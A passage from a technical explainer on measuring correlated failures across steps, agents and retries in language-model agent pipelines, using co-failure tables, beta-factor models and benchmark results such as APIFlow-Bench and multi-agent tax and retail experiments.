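| | Permission check wrong | Permission check right |
|---|---|---|
| Query wrong | 14 | 6 |
| Query right | 10 | 370 |

The query fails in 5 per cent of runs and the check in 6 per cent. If they failed independently, both would fail in about one of the 400 runs, but both failed in 14.

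Three statistics are in common use for such a table. The *overlap* is the number of runs in which both steps fail, divided by the number in which at least one does. Here it is 14/30, or 0.47. *Phi* is the ordinary correlation between the two failures, which is 0.62. The *odds ratio* compares the odds that the check is wrong when the query is wrong (14 to 6) with the odds when the query is right (10 to 370):

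odds ratio = (14 × 370) / (6 × 10) = 86

An odds ratio of 1 means that the steps are independent. Papers often report its logarithm, which is then 0.

Overlap and phi both depend on the steps' failure rates. Two independent steps that each fail half the time have an overlap of one third. If one step fails in 10 per cent of runs and another in 30 per cent, one third is also the highest overlap they can have, because the second step must fail alone at least twice as often as both fail together. Phi cannot exceed 0.51 for that pair, however strong the connection. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and it stays the same if the analyst multiplies a whole row or column of the table by a constant, so it is better for comparing pairs with different failure rates. Overlap is easier to use because it directly shows how often a second agent fails alongside the first.

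The same table also gives an estimate of c, the probability of a shared cause that always fails both steps. Rearranging the beta-factor formula for two steps gives

c = 1 − p₁p₂ / P(both succeed)

which is 1 − (0.95 × 0.94)/0.925, or 0.035. That makes β about 0.69 for the query and 0.58 for the check. The formula assumes that the steps are otherwise independent, so if a wrong query can also *cause* a wrong check, the estimate of c will include those cascades.

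### Separating the task from the run

Suppose the 400 runs are ten attempts at each of 40 tasks. The co-failure table would look the same whether the 14 joint failures were spread over many tasks, because the agent occasionally misreads a request it usually understands, or all came from two tasks it nearly always gets wrong.

Steps that fail independently within every task can look strongly dependent when runs from easy and hard tasks are pooled. If each of two such steps fails 1 per cent of the time on nine tasks out of ten, but 50 per cent of the time on the tenth, phi over all the runs is 0.39.

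Repeated runs make it possible to separate the two sources. The analyst pairs the query from one run with the permission check from a *different* run of the same task. A chance misreading in one run can't affect the other, so if these mismatched pairs fail together more often than independence predicts, the reason must lie in the task (or in something else the runs share, such as a tool outage). In symbols, the covariance in the ordinary table is the sum of two parts:

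total covariance = covariance between tasks + average covariance within a task

In the example, both steps fail in 3.5 per cent of runs. If they failed independently, both would fail in 0.3 per cent, so the total covariance is 0.032. If the mismatched pairs fail together 1.3 per cent of the time, differences between tasks account for 0.010 of that, and the remaining 0.022 comes from what happens within individual runs.

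Predicting the average success rate over the same mix of tasks requires the total, but judging whether another attempt is worthwhile requires the split, because a new attempt may avoid a chance misreading while still facing the same task.

The split also affects how much the team has really learned. If two runs of the same task have outcomes with correlation ρ, and each task gets m runs, the variance of an estimated failure rate is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

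1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 400 runs provide only about as much information as 108 runs of different tasks. The team needs at least two runs per task to separate the two kinds of variation. Beyond that, adding new tasks is usually more informative than repeating the same ones.

### An experiment with shared models

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how much two agents' failures overlap when they run on the same model. In each of 18,000 runs, one agent handed its work to a second, and the run succeeded only if both met all the hard requirements. Six generators produced the tasks, which covered retail work, such as calculating orders and applying refund rules, and financial work, such as checking transaction limits and watchlists. Program code, rather than a language model, scored every answer. The team recorded its hypotheses, sample sizes and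 main statistic in the project's repository before collecting the data.

The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second agent used the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same company in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 in another 6,000.

| | Same model | Different model, same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
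| Only the first failed | 189 | 66 | 289 |
| Only the second failed | 52 | 757 | 225 |
| Neither failed | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Overlap | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.5% |
| Phi | 0.916 | 0.747 | 0.817 |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

When two agents ran on the same model and at least one failed, both failed 90.0 per cent of the time. Both failed in 36.3 per cent of all missions, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. A mission succeeded only if both agents were right, which makes it a series system, so the dependence raised the success rate, as the covariance identity predicts. Independence would have given a success rate of 38 per cent, but 60 per cent of the missions succeeded.

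Giving the second agent a different model reduced the association on every statistic. The same was true in two smaller sets of missions with other arrangements of agents.

Changing the vendor as well did not consistently reduce the association further. By overlap and phi, failures were more closely associated between the two agents from different vendors than between the two different models from one vendor. This is mostly due to the failure rates. The smaller Mistral model failed 51 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for Gemma, and its 757 solitary failures lower the overlap for the same-vendor pair. The odds ratio is slightly lower for the different-vendor pair, but the difference is within sampling error.

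Bhardwaj and colleagues registered the hypothesis that dependence would fall at each of the three levels, and it failed. Their registered main statistic was twice the covariance, and they disclose that they began to emphasise the odds ratio only after seeing the reversal. The comparison between the same model and a different one comes out the same way on either statistic.

A more serious difficulty in estimating c is that the second agent received the first agent's output. Errors could therefore spread through the handoff, so the table mixes common causes with cascades. In one of the smaller experiments, three agents worked without seeing one another's output, and two of them always ran on Mistral Small. When either of those two failed, both failed in about 83 to 85 per cent of cases, and their odds ratio was roughly 160 to 205. Failures therefore coincide even without a handoff. The higher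 odds ratio of 784 in the main experiment suggests that the handoff may add to the effect, but the two setups also differ in other ways, and Bhardwaj and colleagues do not claim to have separated the two mechanisms.

The results come from a preprint and from small models that failed nearly 40 per cent of the time or more on two kinds of business task, so the 90 per cent figure shouldn't be used in fault trees for other systems. Switching to a different model also changes the level of ability, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The team ran the conditions one after another on a single day. It ran each mission only once, so nobody can tell how much of the overlap comes from hard tasks and how much from chance events within a run.

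The numbers can change a lot with a stronger model. When the first agent ran on Grok 4.5, it failed in only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent, still on Mistral Small, failed in all 33 of those and in 80 others. The overlap was 29 per cent, but that was the highest value possible with those failure rates.

### Why pairs do not settle a longer series

A team with ten steps could build 45 co-failure tables and still not know how often all ten steps succeed. Li's patterns with three steps made this point with rather contrived numbers. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a constructed example that would be harder to dismiss. Each of three components succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5 per cent of the time. Two joint distributions fit these figures exactly:

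| Outcome | Hidden-factor pattern | Worst-case pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 0.392 | 0.330 |
| A given pair succeeds | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| A given component succeeds | 0.600 | 0.600 |

In the hidden-factor pattern, every run has an unseen quality that raises or lowers all three components' chances of success together. Statisticians call this model a one-factor Gaussian copula, a standard choice in reliability work. In the worst-case pattern, no run has exactly one success.

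Component 1 succeeds in 60 per cent of runs. Components 1 and 2 both succeed in 46.5 per cent of runs, as do components 1 and 3. These groups both lie within the 60 per cent, so they must overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33.0 per cent of runs, which gives the lower limit of 0.330 for all three succeeding. The upper limit is 0.465, since all three cannot succeed more often than two of them do.

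Collecting more data does not fix the hidden-factor model's estimate if the worst-case pattern is the true one. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated this case, using the fitted model to calculate a lower bound that should be at or below the true success rate 95 per cent of the time. The bound was correct in 36 per cent of the simulations with 250 runs and in only 1 per cent with 2,000 runs, as it tightened around the wrong value, 0.392. When the simulated data came from the hidden-factor model, the bound was correct about 95 per cent of the time, so the calculation itself worked properly.

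### A bound without a dependence model

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead propose finding the lowest success rate consistent with the measurements. With four steps, a run has 16 possible patterns of right and wrong. The unknowns are the probabilities of these patterns, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Every measured rate, such as how often steps 1 and 3 are both right, is a sum of some of these probabilities. The computer looks for the set of probabilities that agrees with all the measured rates and makes the all-right pattern as rare as possible. Minimising a sum under constraints of this kind is a *linear program*, and standard software solves a small one almost instantly.

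Measured rates have sampling error, so the program only requires each rate to lie within a confidence interval. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95 per cent confidence, they should all contain the true rates. The result is a lower bound on the true success rate that should hold whatever the pattern of dependence.

They applied this to four agents that ran on the same model and attempted the same 717 missions. All four were right on 53.3 per cent of the missions. The floor was 0.2455 when calculated from the four individual success rates and the six rates at which both agents in a pair were right. Adding the four rates at which all three agents in a trio were right raised it to 0.4116. The improvement came entirely from using more of the information in the same data.

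The remaining gap, between 0.41 and 0.53, is mostly an allowance for sampling error. If the measured rates were exact, the rates for pairs would place the success rate between 0.508 and 0.557, and the rates for triples would narrow that to between 0.527 and 0.534. Once the rates for triples are known, the unknown part of the dependence hardly matters, and the team mainly needs more runs.

Counting directly is simpler and better here, because all four agents attempted the same missions and all four were right in 382 of them. The usual 95 per cent lower bound for 382 successes in 717 attempts is about 0.50, well above both floors. Bhardwaj and colleagues also use the direct count when someone has run the whole system from end to end. The linear program is useful when nobody has, for example when a team has tested overlapping groups of three steps but never the full task. The program grows quickly,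 since 20 steps have 1,048,576 patterns, so for long tasks the analyst would have to combine steps into blocks and accept a looser bound.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose each step fails 5 per cent of the time and β is 0.1. The shared cause then has probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so it appears on average once in 200 runs. An estimate of this probability typically has a relative error of about 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the shared cause appears in the recorded runs.

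| Runs | Expected shared-cause events | Chance of seeing none | Typical error in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 600 | 3 | 5% | 58% |
| 5,000 | 25 | negligible | 20% |
| 20,000 | 100 | negligible | 10% |

If a team sees no shared-cause failures in 600 runs, it can say with 95 per cent confidence only that c is below about 0.005, because at c = 0.005 the chance of seeing none would be 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A shared cause may still exist, and the runs do not rule out a β of nearly 0.1.

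For a 20-step series, 600 runs may be plenty, because a β between 0 and 0.1 changes the success rate only slightly, as the earlier table for the beta factor showed. For three redundant attempts, 600 runs leave the chance that all three fail almost completely uncertain. A stronger shared cause is easier to measure, since a misreading that affects 2 per cent of runs would appear in about 12 of the 600.

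Some joint failures are coincidences, which makes it harder to count the ones with a shared cause. With only two steps and β = 0.1, a team should expect about four joint failures in 600 runs, three from the shared cause and one from chance. The team may be able to tell which is which by reading the logs. In a longer task, the other steps may also help, because a run in which 15 of 20 steps are wrong is unlikely to be a coincidence.

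Repeated tasks weaken the bound further. Suppose the 600 runs are ten attempts at each of 60 tasks, and the cause is a property of the task, such as a skill it requires. The team has then had only 60 chances to find it, so if no task is affected, the upper bound on the share of affected tasks is about 3/60, or 5 per cent.

When there are no events, an analyst can get a nonzero estimate by adding a fraction of an event to the count. Kelly and Hemphill tested adding 0.5 or 0.175, which for 600 runs would give about 0.0008 or 0.0003. In their simulations these corrections tended to overestimate the probabilities, but mainly because the true values were tiny. With agents, the true value could easily be higher than either estimate, so it would be wise to report the upper bound as well.

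The other way to get more events is to pool runs from several kinds of task, or from successive versions of a model if the team has some reason to think that the new version fails in the same ways. Kelly and Hemphill simulated pooling for reactors by combining records from three plants with different failure rates. In their harder case, every method did badly for the plant with the fewest joint failures, and estimates of the probability that four or five given units would fail together were about 100 to 6,000 times too high. The other two plants had supplied most of the events. A team that pools its runs should therefore check whether the joint failures come mainly from one kind of task before it applies the result to the others.

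## Checking the predictions against measured task chains

A team that knows its step success rates can test the independence product by multiplying the rates and comparing the result with the share of whole runs that succeed. A difference between the two may mean that the steps share a cause of failure, but it can also come from the way the team measured the steps or graded the runs, or from tasks that get harder as they get longer.

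### What a gap can mean

Step rates can come from the whole runs, from separate tests of the same steps, or from other, usually shorter, tasks. The source can affect the prediction even when the agent and task are the same. In the earlier example of the misread goal, 80.2 per cent of 20-step runs succeed. Step rates from those runs predict 54.6 per cent, which is far too low. If the team instead tested each step separately, with instructions too clear to misread, it would predict 81.8 per cent, which is slightly too high.

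When the step success rates come from the same runs as the overall success rate, and a run succeeds exactly when every step is right, the gap between the overall rate and the product of the step rates reflects only dependence between steps and sampling error. An overall rate above the product then means that failures are clustered in fewer runs than they would be if steps failed independently. The data don't show whether a shared cause affected each of those runs, one error led to another, or some tasks were harder.

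Other designs allow more explanations:

| Result | Reasons other than dependence between the steps |
|---|---|
| Above the product | The grader skips some steps in the whole run; the agent repairs early errors; early work makes later steps easier |
| Below the product | The separate step tests were easier; the whole task has requirements that no step test covers; later steps get less effort or run into a limit on time or tokens |

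*ChainWorld* (2026), which joins separate desktop-computer tasks into longer sessions, gives an example of lost effort. A language model classified 320 failed runs by their main fault. In one of these faults, the agent keeps working on the first task and barely starts the others. Scores from testing those later tasks separately would overestimate how well the agent does on them in the chain.

### Four questions in a row

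Lin and colleagues ran a small test that avoids most of these difficulties. They put four unrelated questions in each chain and had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer them either in one context or in four separate ones. The questions were maths word problems or trivia, with 150 chains for each combination of question type and context setup. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. They measured the step success rates on the same chains.

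| Chains | Product of step rates | Chains with all four right | Average correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, one context | 0.372 | 0.420 | 0.089 |
| Maths, separate contexts | 0.392 | 0.380 | 0.000 |
| Trivia, one context | 0.300 | 0.293 | 0.001 |
| Trivia, separate contexts | 0.284 | 0.287 | 0.019 |

The trivia products are the average accuracy raised to the fourth power. Only the maths chains in one context did noticeably better than the product, by about seven chains in 150. The 95 per cent interval for their correlation, 0.023 to 0.159, barely excludes zero, and Lin and colleagues did not correct for testing four conditions. These results are weak evidence of dependence and better evidence that the product works when the steps have little in common.

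An agent's steps usually have more in common than four unrelated questions, because later steps use earlier results. Lin and colleagues also tested two models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every length beyond a few steps, the product underestimated the share of runs still free of errors.

The maths chains also show how a team could mistake overconfidence for correlated errors. The model stated its confidence in each answer. A team that multiplied these confidences to predict the success of the one-context chains would get an average of 0.84, twice the actual success rate. The prediction would be too high because the model was right 78 per cent of the time while its stated confidence was at least 90 per cent. Dependence between steps raised success by about 0.05, so it made the gap smaller.

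### Twenty segments of an API workflow

*APIFlow-Bench* has much longer chains and a much larger gap. The software company Postman generated 13 simulated online services, called worlds, for the benchmark. Each world has a storyline of up to 20 segments, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Every segment is also available as a separate "solo" task, and the chains run from the first segment to a chosen later one, so solo tasks and chains can be compared on the same service with the same tools. Nineteen models attempted 241 solo tasks and 226 chains five times each, and code graded the results.

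OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of its solo attempts. Raising that rate to the 20th power predicts a pass rate of about 35 per cent on 20-segment chains. The model actually passed 40 of 55 runs (72.7 per cent) in the eleven worlds with chains of that length.

A beta factor can reproduce this result. If all segments have the same failure rate, q = 0.051, the series formula gives

(1 − c)¹⁹ = 0.949²⁰ / 0.727

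so c is 0.038 and β is 0.038/0.051, or 0.74. On this reading, a shared cause spoils all 20 segments in about 4 per cent of runs, and in the rest each segment fails by itself 1.4 per cent of the time.

The fit proves very little, because β can be chosen to match any success rate between 0.351 and 0.949. Predicting GPT-5.5's results at other chain lengths with β fixed at 0.74 is more informative.

| Segments | Independence product | Beta factor, β = 0.74 | Measured |
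|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.770 | 0.897 | 0.923 |
| 10 | 0.592 | 0.837 | 0.750 |
| 15 | 0.456 | 0.780 | 0.727 |
| 20 | 0.351 | 0.727 | 0.727 (used for the fit) |

The beta factor predicts the measured rates much better than the independence product does. But its predictions fall steadily, while the measured rate drops between 5 and 10 segments and then hardly changes. With only 11 to 13 worlds at each length, the mismatch could be due to chance.

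β is also very uncertain because there were few worlds. The 90 per cent interval for the 20-segment success rate, which accounts for repeated attempts in the same world, runs from 45.5 to 90.9 per cent. Even if the solo rate is exact, that interval corresponds to a β between 0.27 and 0.96.

In two of the eleven worlds, no model passed the 20-segment chain. The graders there check intermediate steps that the chain's condensed instruction doesn't mention, although a reference solution passes. The developers leave open whether the models failed because of the instruction or because of limited ability. Without those two worlds, GPT-5.5's success rate is 88.9 per cent, which gives a β of 0.94 at the same solo rate.

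### Fitting the same result without a shared cause

The developers suggest two reasons for the gap. First, grading is selective. A chain's grader checks the answer and final state for the last segment, but checks earlier segments only where later work depends on them. Second, competence is correlated within a session, so a model that handles a world's early segments tends to handle the later ones too.

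Selective grading alone could be enough. If success in effect required only six of the 20 segments, and they failed independently, the predicted rate would be 0.949⁶, or 0.73. This is plausible because, outside the worlds that no model passed, successful 20-segment runs used a median of 14 tool calls. That is less than one per segment, so the agents probably skipped some of the work that the solo tasks require.

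Differences between worlds could also produce the result for GPT-5.5. The eleven worlds contain 220 segments. Suppose the model always fails 11 segments and always passes the other 209, for a solo rate of 95 per cent. If the 11 failing segments are spread over only three worlds, the model passes the chain in the other eight, a rate of 72.7 per cent. If each world had one failing segment, the model would pass no chains. Failures cluster in the first case, but nothing that happens during a run causes the clustering, and rerunning the chain would not help.

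Inequality *within* a chain has the opposite effect, because for a given average success rate, the product is highest when all segments are equally reliable. Two segments at 0.90 and 1.00 give 0.900, while two at 0.95 give 0.9025. Unequal segments within each chain therefore can't explain why success is higher than the product.

The developers' main comparison accounts for differences between worlds. They multiplied the solo rates separately for each model and world, then pooled the results for the nine worlds that at least one model passed. The predicted rate for 20 segments was 41.4 per cent, but the models achieved 74.4 per cent. Differences in average difficulty between models or worlds can't explain that gap, so the remaining explanations are selective grading and correlated competence.

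Of the 855 runs in the nine worlds, 219 failed. In 169 of these, the agent passed every check on the state of the service and failed only on the answer it submitted at the end. All but two of those 169 came from two worlds, and in the other seven the models passed about 92 per cent of runs. Most failures therefore seem to come from a difficult final answer in a particular task, rather than from a cause that spoils many segments at once.

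The tasks and transcripts are public, so anyone could investigate the gap further. Multiplying the solo rates for only the segments that each chain's grader checks would show how much of the gap comes from selective grading. Grading all 20 segments in the recorded chains would give step rates from the same runs, and any gap that remained would come from dependence between steps.

### Extrapolating from short tasks

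Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report the opposite result: models succeeded on long tasks less often than predicted. They gave 396 tasks to ten open-weight models and recorded 23,392 runs. The tasks covered software engineering, web research and document processing, and were grouped by how long a person would need to complete them: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, or over 2 hours. Each model attempted each task three times with a standard agent program and three times with one that added a notepad for memory.

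With the standard program, average success was 76.3 per cent on short tasks, 59.8 on medium, 50.5 on long and 52.1 on very long ones. Khanal and colleagues compared this decline with a geometric extrapolation that treats a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four. In the two cases they quote, the models did worse than predicted. Mistral Nemo passed 53.5 per cent of short tasks, which gives a prediction of 28.6 per cent for medium ones, but it passed 12.1. Qwen3 30B passed 22.2 per cent of long tasks, compared with a prediction of 33.0.

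Applying the same powers to the published figures for all ten models gives a different picture:

| Tasks | Average extrapolation | Average measured | Models below their extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (second power) | 62.1% | 59.8% | 6 of 10 |
| Long (fourth power) | 45.6% | 50.5% | 2 of 10 |

On long tasks, eight of the ten models did better than the extrapolation. The general claim that success falls faster than geometrically therefore fails even by the paper's own measure, although it may hold for particular models.

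The measure of task length is also doubtful. A typical long task takes a person far more than four times as long as a short one, but the ratio of tool calls depends on the kind of work. Judging by the paper's examples, a short software task takes 4 to 6 calls and a long one takes 15 to 25, so a fourth power is about right for software. But a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 calls, compared with 3 to 5 for a short one. That may be why the average partial-credit score for document tasks barely moved, from 0.74 on short tasks to 0.71 on very long ones, while the score for software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

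A more basic problem is that the long tasks differ from the short ones in more than length. One short task is to correct a single off-by-one error, while a long one is to add login tokens to four parts of a web application, so there is no reason to expect the same failure rate per step. The experiment also stopped any run that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which long tasks are more likely to do. The experiment therefore cannot separate dependence between steps from changes in difficulty.

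Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to positively correlated errors, partly because of the mistaken derivation discussed earlier. They also point to early failures. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1 per cent of short runs and 25 per cent of very long runs. But no earlier error can explain a failure on the first subtask, so the increase suggests that long tasks are harder from the start, perhaps because agents misunderstand them more often.

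### Five decisions about a tax

Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, kept the task and its length fixed and varied how many workers shared it. Each value added tax (VAT) case needs five decisions: the type of goods or services, the country whose rules apply, the rate, any exemption, and the "reverse charge", which determines whether the supplier or the customer accounts for the tax. Four configurations used one, two, three and five workers, and the fifth configuration used a single agent without the coordinating software. All five used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and each handled 40 invented cases five times.

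Before reporting results, Santos used the independence product as a baseline and expected that success could differ from it in either direction. Success could be higher if errors clustered on the same hard cases, or lower if errors were scattered or arose in handovers between workers.

Accuracy was 0.72 with one worker, 0.83 with two or three, 0.77 with five, and 0.755 for the single agent. Santos reports which decision went wrong first in each of the 219 failed runs, but doesn't give the accuracy of each decision or compare the product of those accuracies with the overall accuracy.

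With two workers, the first wrong decision was the rate in 15 of 200 runs and the reverse charge in 19. The rate was therefore right in 92.5 per cent of runs, and the reverse charge was right in 166 of the remaining 185, or 89.7 per cent. Multiplying these gives 0.83, exactly the measured accuracy. This match is guaranteed by the chain rule, because the second percentage is calculated only from runs where the rate was right, so it is not a test of the predictions.

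A real test needs the reverse charge's accuracy over all 200 runs, including the 15 with a wrong rate. If the exemption decision was always right, two extreme cases are possible:

| Reverse charge in the 15 runs with a wrong rate | Its accuracy over all runs | Independence product | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 0.830 | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Always right | 0.905 | 0.837 | 0.830 |

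The first-error counts are therefore consistent with either positive or negative dependence. Positive dependence seems more likely because the reverse-charge decision includes calculating the tax from the rate, so a wrong rate would usually make that decision wrong too. This would be a cascade, in which one error causes another, rather than a common-cause failure.

The task is also not a strict series, because the system can recover from an error. In a separate test, Santos replaced one decision in each case with a false record that the automatic checks would accept. In the four coordinated configurations, 31 to 41 per cent of those runs still ended with the right answer.

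### Why the results differ

These results conflict only if the predictions all mean the same thing.

| Test | Source of the step rates | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, maths in one context | The same chains | 37.2% | 42.0% |
| *APIFlow-Bench*, nine worlds | The same segments, attempted separately | 41.4% | 74.4% |
| Khanal and colleagues, medium tasks | Different, shorter tasks | 62.1% | 59.8% |
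| Khanal and colleagues, long tasks | Different, shorter tasks | 45.6% | 50.5% |

Rates from the same runs are evidence of how failures combine. So far they point to positive dependence, if anything. The 18,000 two-agent missions described in the last section fit that pattern, with 60 per cent succeeding where independence predicted 38 per cent. Rates from short tasks can be used to test whether performance on those tasks carries over to long ones, but the result depends on changes in difficulty and any limits on the run as well as on dependence.

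A beta factor can't correct a forecast that was too high, because any positive β raises the predicted pass rate. Mistral Nemo passed 12.1 per cent of medium tasks, against a prediction of 28.6 per cent. The team needs more accurate step rates for the longer tasks.

Agreement between prediction and measurement does not show that the steps are independent, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. *APIFlow-Bench* reports that the pooled prediction and the measured rate for two-segment chains are both about 84 per cent, but that large differences between the two in individual worlds offset each other.

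### A checklist for claims about dependence

Anyone who claims that agents' steps fail together, or that they don't, should be able to answer these questions:

1. **Where did the step rates come from?** Only rates from the same runs isolate dependence. Stated confidences are not success rates.
2. **Does success in the whole run require every step in the product?** If the grader skips steps, the product should leave them out too.
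3. **Did the analyst multiply within each task before averaging?** If steps always succeed on half the tasks and succeed 90 per cent of the time on the rest, 56 per cent of 20-step runs succeed. Multiplying the average rate of 95 per cent gives 36 per cent, even though the steps are independent within every task.
4. **Were the conditions the same?** Clearer instructions, a prepared starting point or a looser token limit can make a separate step test easier than the same step in a full run.
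5. **Could the agent repair its errors?** If so, the analyst should score each step as it stands at the end of the run.
6. **How many different tasks are there?** Fifty-five runs in eleven worlds are closer to eleven observations than to 55, so the error bars should come from resampling whole tasks.
7. **Does the fitted model predict anything else?** A β fitted to one success rate should also predict the rate at other lengths, and how many runs have no errors, one error or many.
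8. **Do the logs show the proposed cause?** If a misread goal explains the gap, the wrong steps should reflect the same misreading, and correcting it in a rerun should fix them together.

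## Judging retries, votes and reviewers

If an agent's success rate is too low, the team can run it again, let several agents vote, or have a second agent review the work. All of these add redundancy, so a shared cause now makes the system less reliable than the independence product implies. Even a weak shared cause that hardly mattered for a chain of steps can account for most of the remaining failures.

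### The floor under repeated attempts

Suppose the coding agent attempts the export feature k times and the team needs only one right version. In the beta-factor model, with c for the probability of the shared cause and q_I for each attempt's own failure rate, the chance of losing all k attempts is

P(all k fail) = c + (1 − c)q_Iᵏ

The second term shrinks with every attempt, but the first stays the same, so the failure probability never falls below c. With c = 0.04 and q_I = 0.3, a single attempt fails 32.8 per cent of the time, and further attempts have this effect:

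| Attempts | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause | Most fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.066 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.042 | 0.197 |
| 9 | 0.00004 | 0.040 | 0.135 |

Three attempts achieve about 90 per cent of the improvement possible from retrying. After that, the team would do better to work on the shared cause of failure.

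For retries, c includes only causes that recur on every attempt at the task. A chance misreading can spoil many steps of one run, but it belongs in q_I because a new attempt may avoid it. A team that estimates c from steps failing together within a run may therefore set the floor for retries too high, and should compare different runs of the same task instead.

### Recognising a right version

The third column of the table assumes that something can pick out the right version. Suppose a checker accepts every right version and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts one. When the shared cause is absent, the accepted version is right with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or 0.92. When it is present, every version is wrong, and the checker eventually accepts one. Overall, the team receives a wrong feature in 11.6 per cent of tasks, nearly three times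 the floor.

Stopping after three rejections would lower that to 9.4 per cent. The team would receive nothing in 3.4 per cent of tasks, which is usually better than receiving a wrong feature without knowing it. The example also favours the checker by assuming that errors from the shared cause are as easy to spot as any others. They are harder to spot with tests that the agent writes from its own misreading.

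A simple majority vote needs no checker, but it can go wrong when most of the attempts fail, even if some are right. The last column of the table shows how often this happens. With five attempts, most fail in 20 per cent of tasks, while a perfect checker would find a right version in all but 4 per cent. Voting does better if the right answers match and the wrong ones differ. The answers must also be comparable, and it is easier to compare tax rates than five versions of an export feature.

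### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. The theory is that different programmers will make different mistakes. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

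The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. Each version then ran on a million test inputs, according to Ganssle, who edits a publication on embedded systems. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually very reliable, but that several of them failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, but limited the conclusion to the particular problem they had set.

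The theory that explains such results comes from Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never meet can still fail on the same ones. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

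P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The chance that both programs fail equals the product of their individual chances of failure only if every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty makes a joint failure more likely than that, even if the programs share no code.

This fits repeated attempts by one agent quite well, with tasks in place of inputs, since each attempt is another random draw from the same process. Suppose the agent fails 1 per cent of the time on 90 per cent of tasks and 50 per cent of the time on the other 10 per cent. Its average failure rate is 0.059, so if two attempts at a task failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0035. The actual probability is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.025, about seven times as high.

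But varying difficulty does not necessarily create a floor. A common-shock model with c = 0.024 and q_I = 0.036 gives the same results as the varying-difficulty model for one and two attempts, but their results differ after that.

| Attempts | Independence product | Varying difficulty | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.0035 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0125 | 0.024 |
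| 5 | below 0.000001 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| 10 | negligible | 0.0001 | 0.024 |

On a hard task with a 50 per cent failure rate, every extra attempt still halves the chance that all of them fail. The failure rate after retries has a floor only if there are some tasks the agent always fails, for example because it lacks a skill. A team that has run each task only twice can't tell whether it has such tasks or only hard ones. If it runs each task ten times, it can see how many never succeed.

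Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. If methods A and B have their own difficulty functions, then

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is negative if the tasks that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and both methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose each method fails half the time on the 10 per cent of tasks that are hard for it, and 1 per cent of the time on the rest. If the two sets of hard tasks don't overlap, both methods fail in 0.1 per cent of tasks. If half of each set overlaps, both fail in 1.3 per cent, and if the sets are identical, in 2.5 per cent. To use two different methods for the export feature, one agent might write a new database query while another reuses the code that already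 fills the reports page.

For years, difficulty functions were only theoretical. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen then measured one in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, using more than six thousand programs written to the same specification. Measuring one for an agent is much easier because the team only has to run the same tasks repeatedly.

### Sixty-seven models on the same questions

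Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often a large and varied group of models fails together. The study covered 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 were wrong on 17. This gives an *all-wrong rate* of 0.052. (Chen writes β for this rate, but it is not the beta factor.)

At least one model answered correctly on 94.8 per cent of these problems, so no method that selects one of the models' answers can score higher. This limit applies to a majority vote, to a router that decides which model gets each question, and to a cascade that tries a cheap model first. The best single model scored 83.6 per cent, so perfect selection would have added only 11.2 percentage points. The limit doesn't apply to a reviewer that repairs an answer or to a fresh attempt, since either could produce a right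 answer that none of the models gave.

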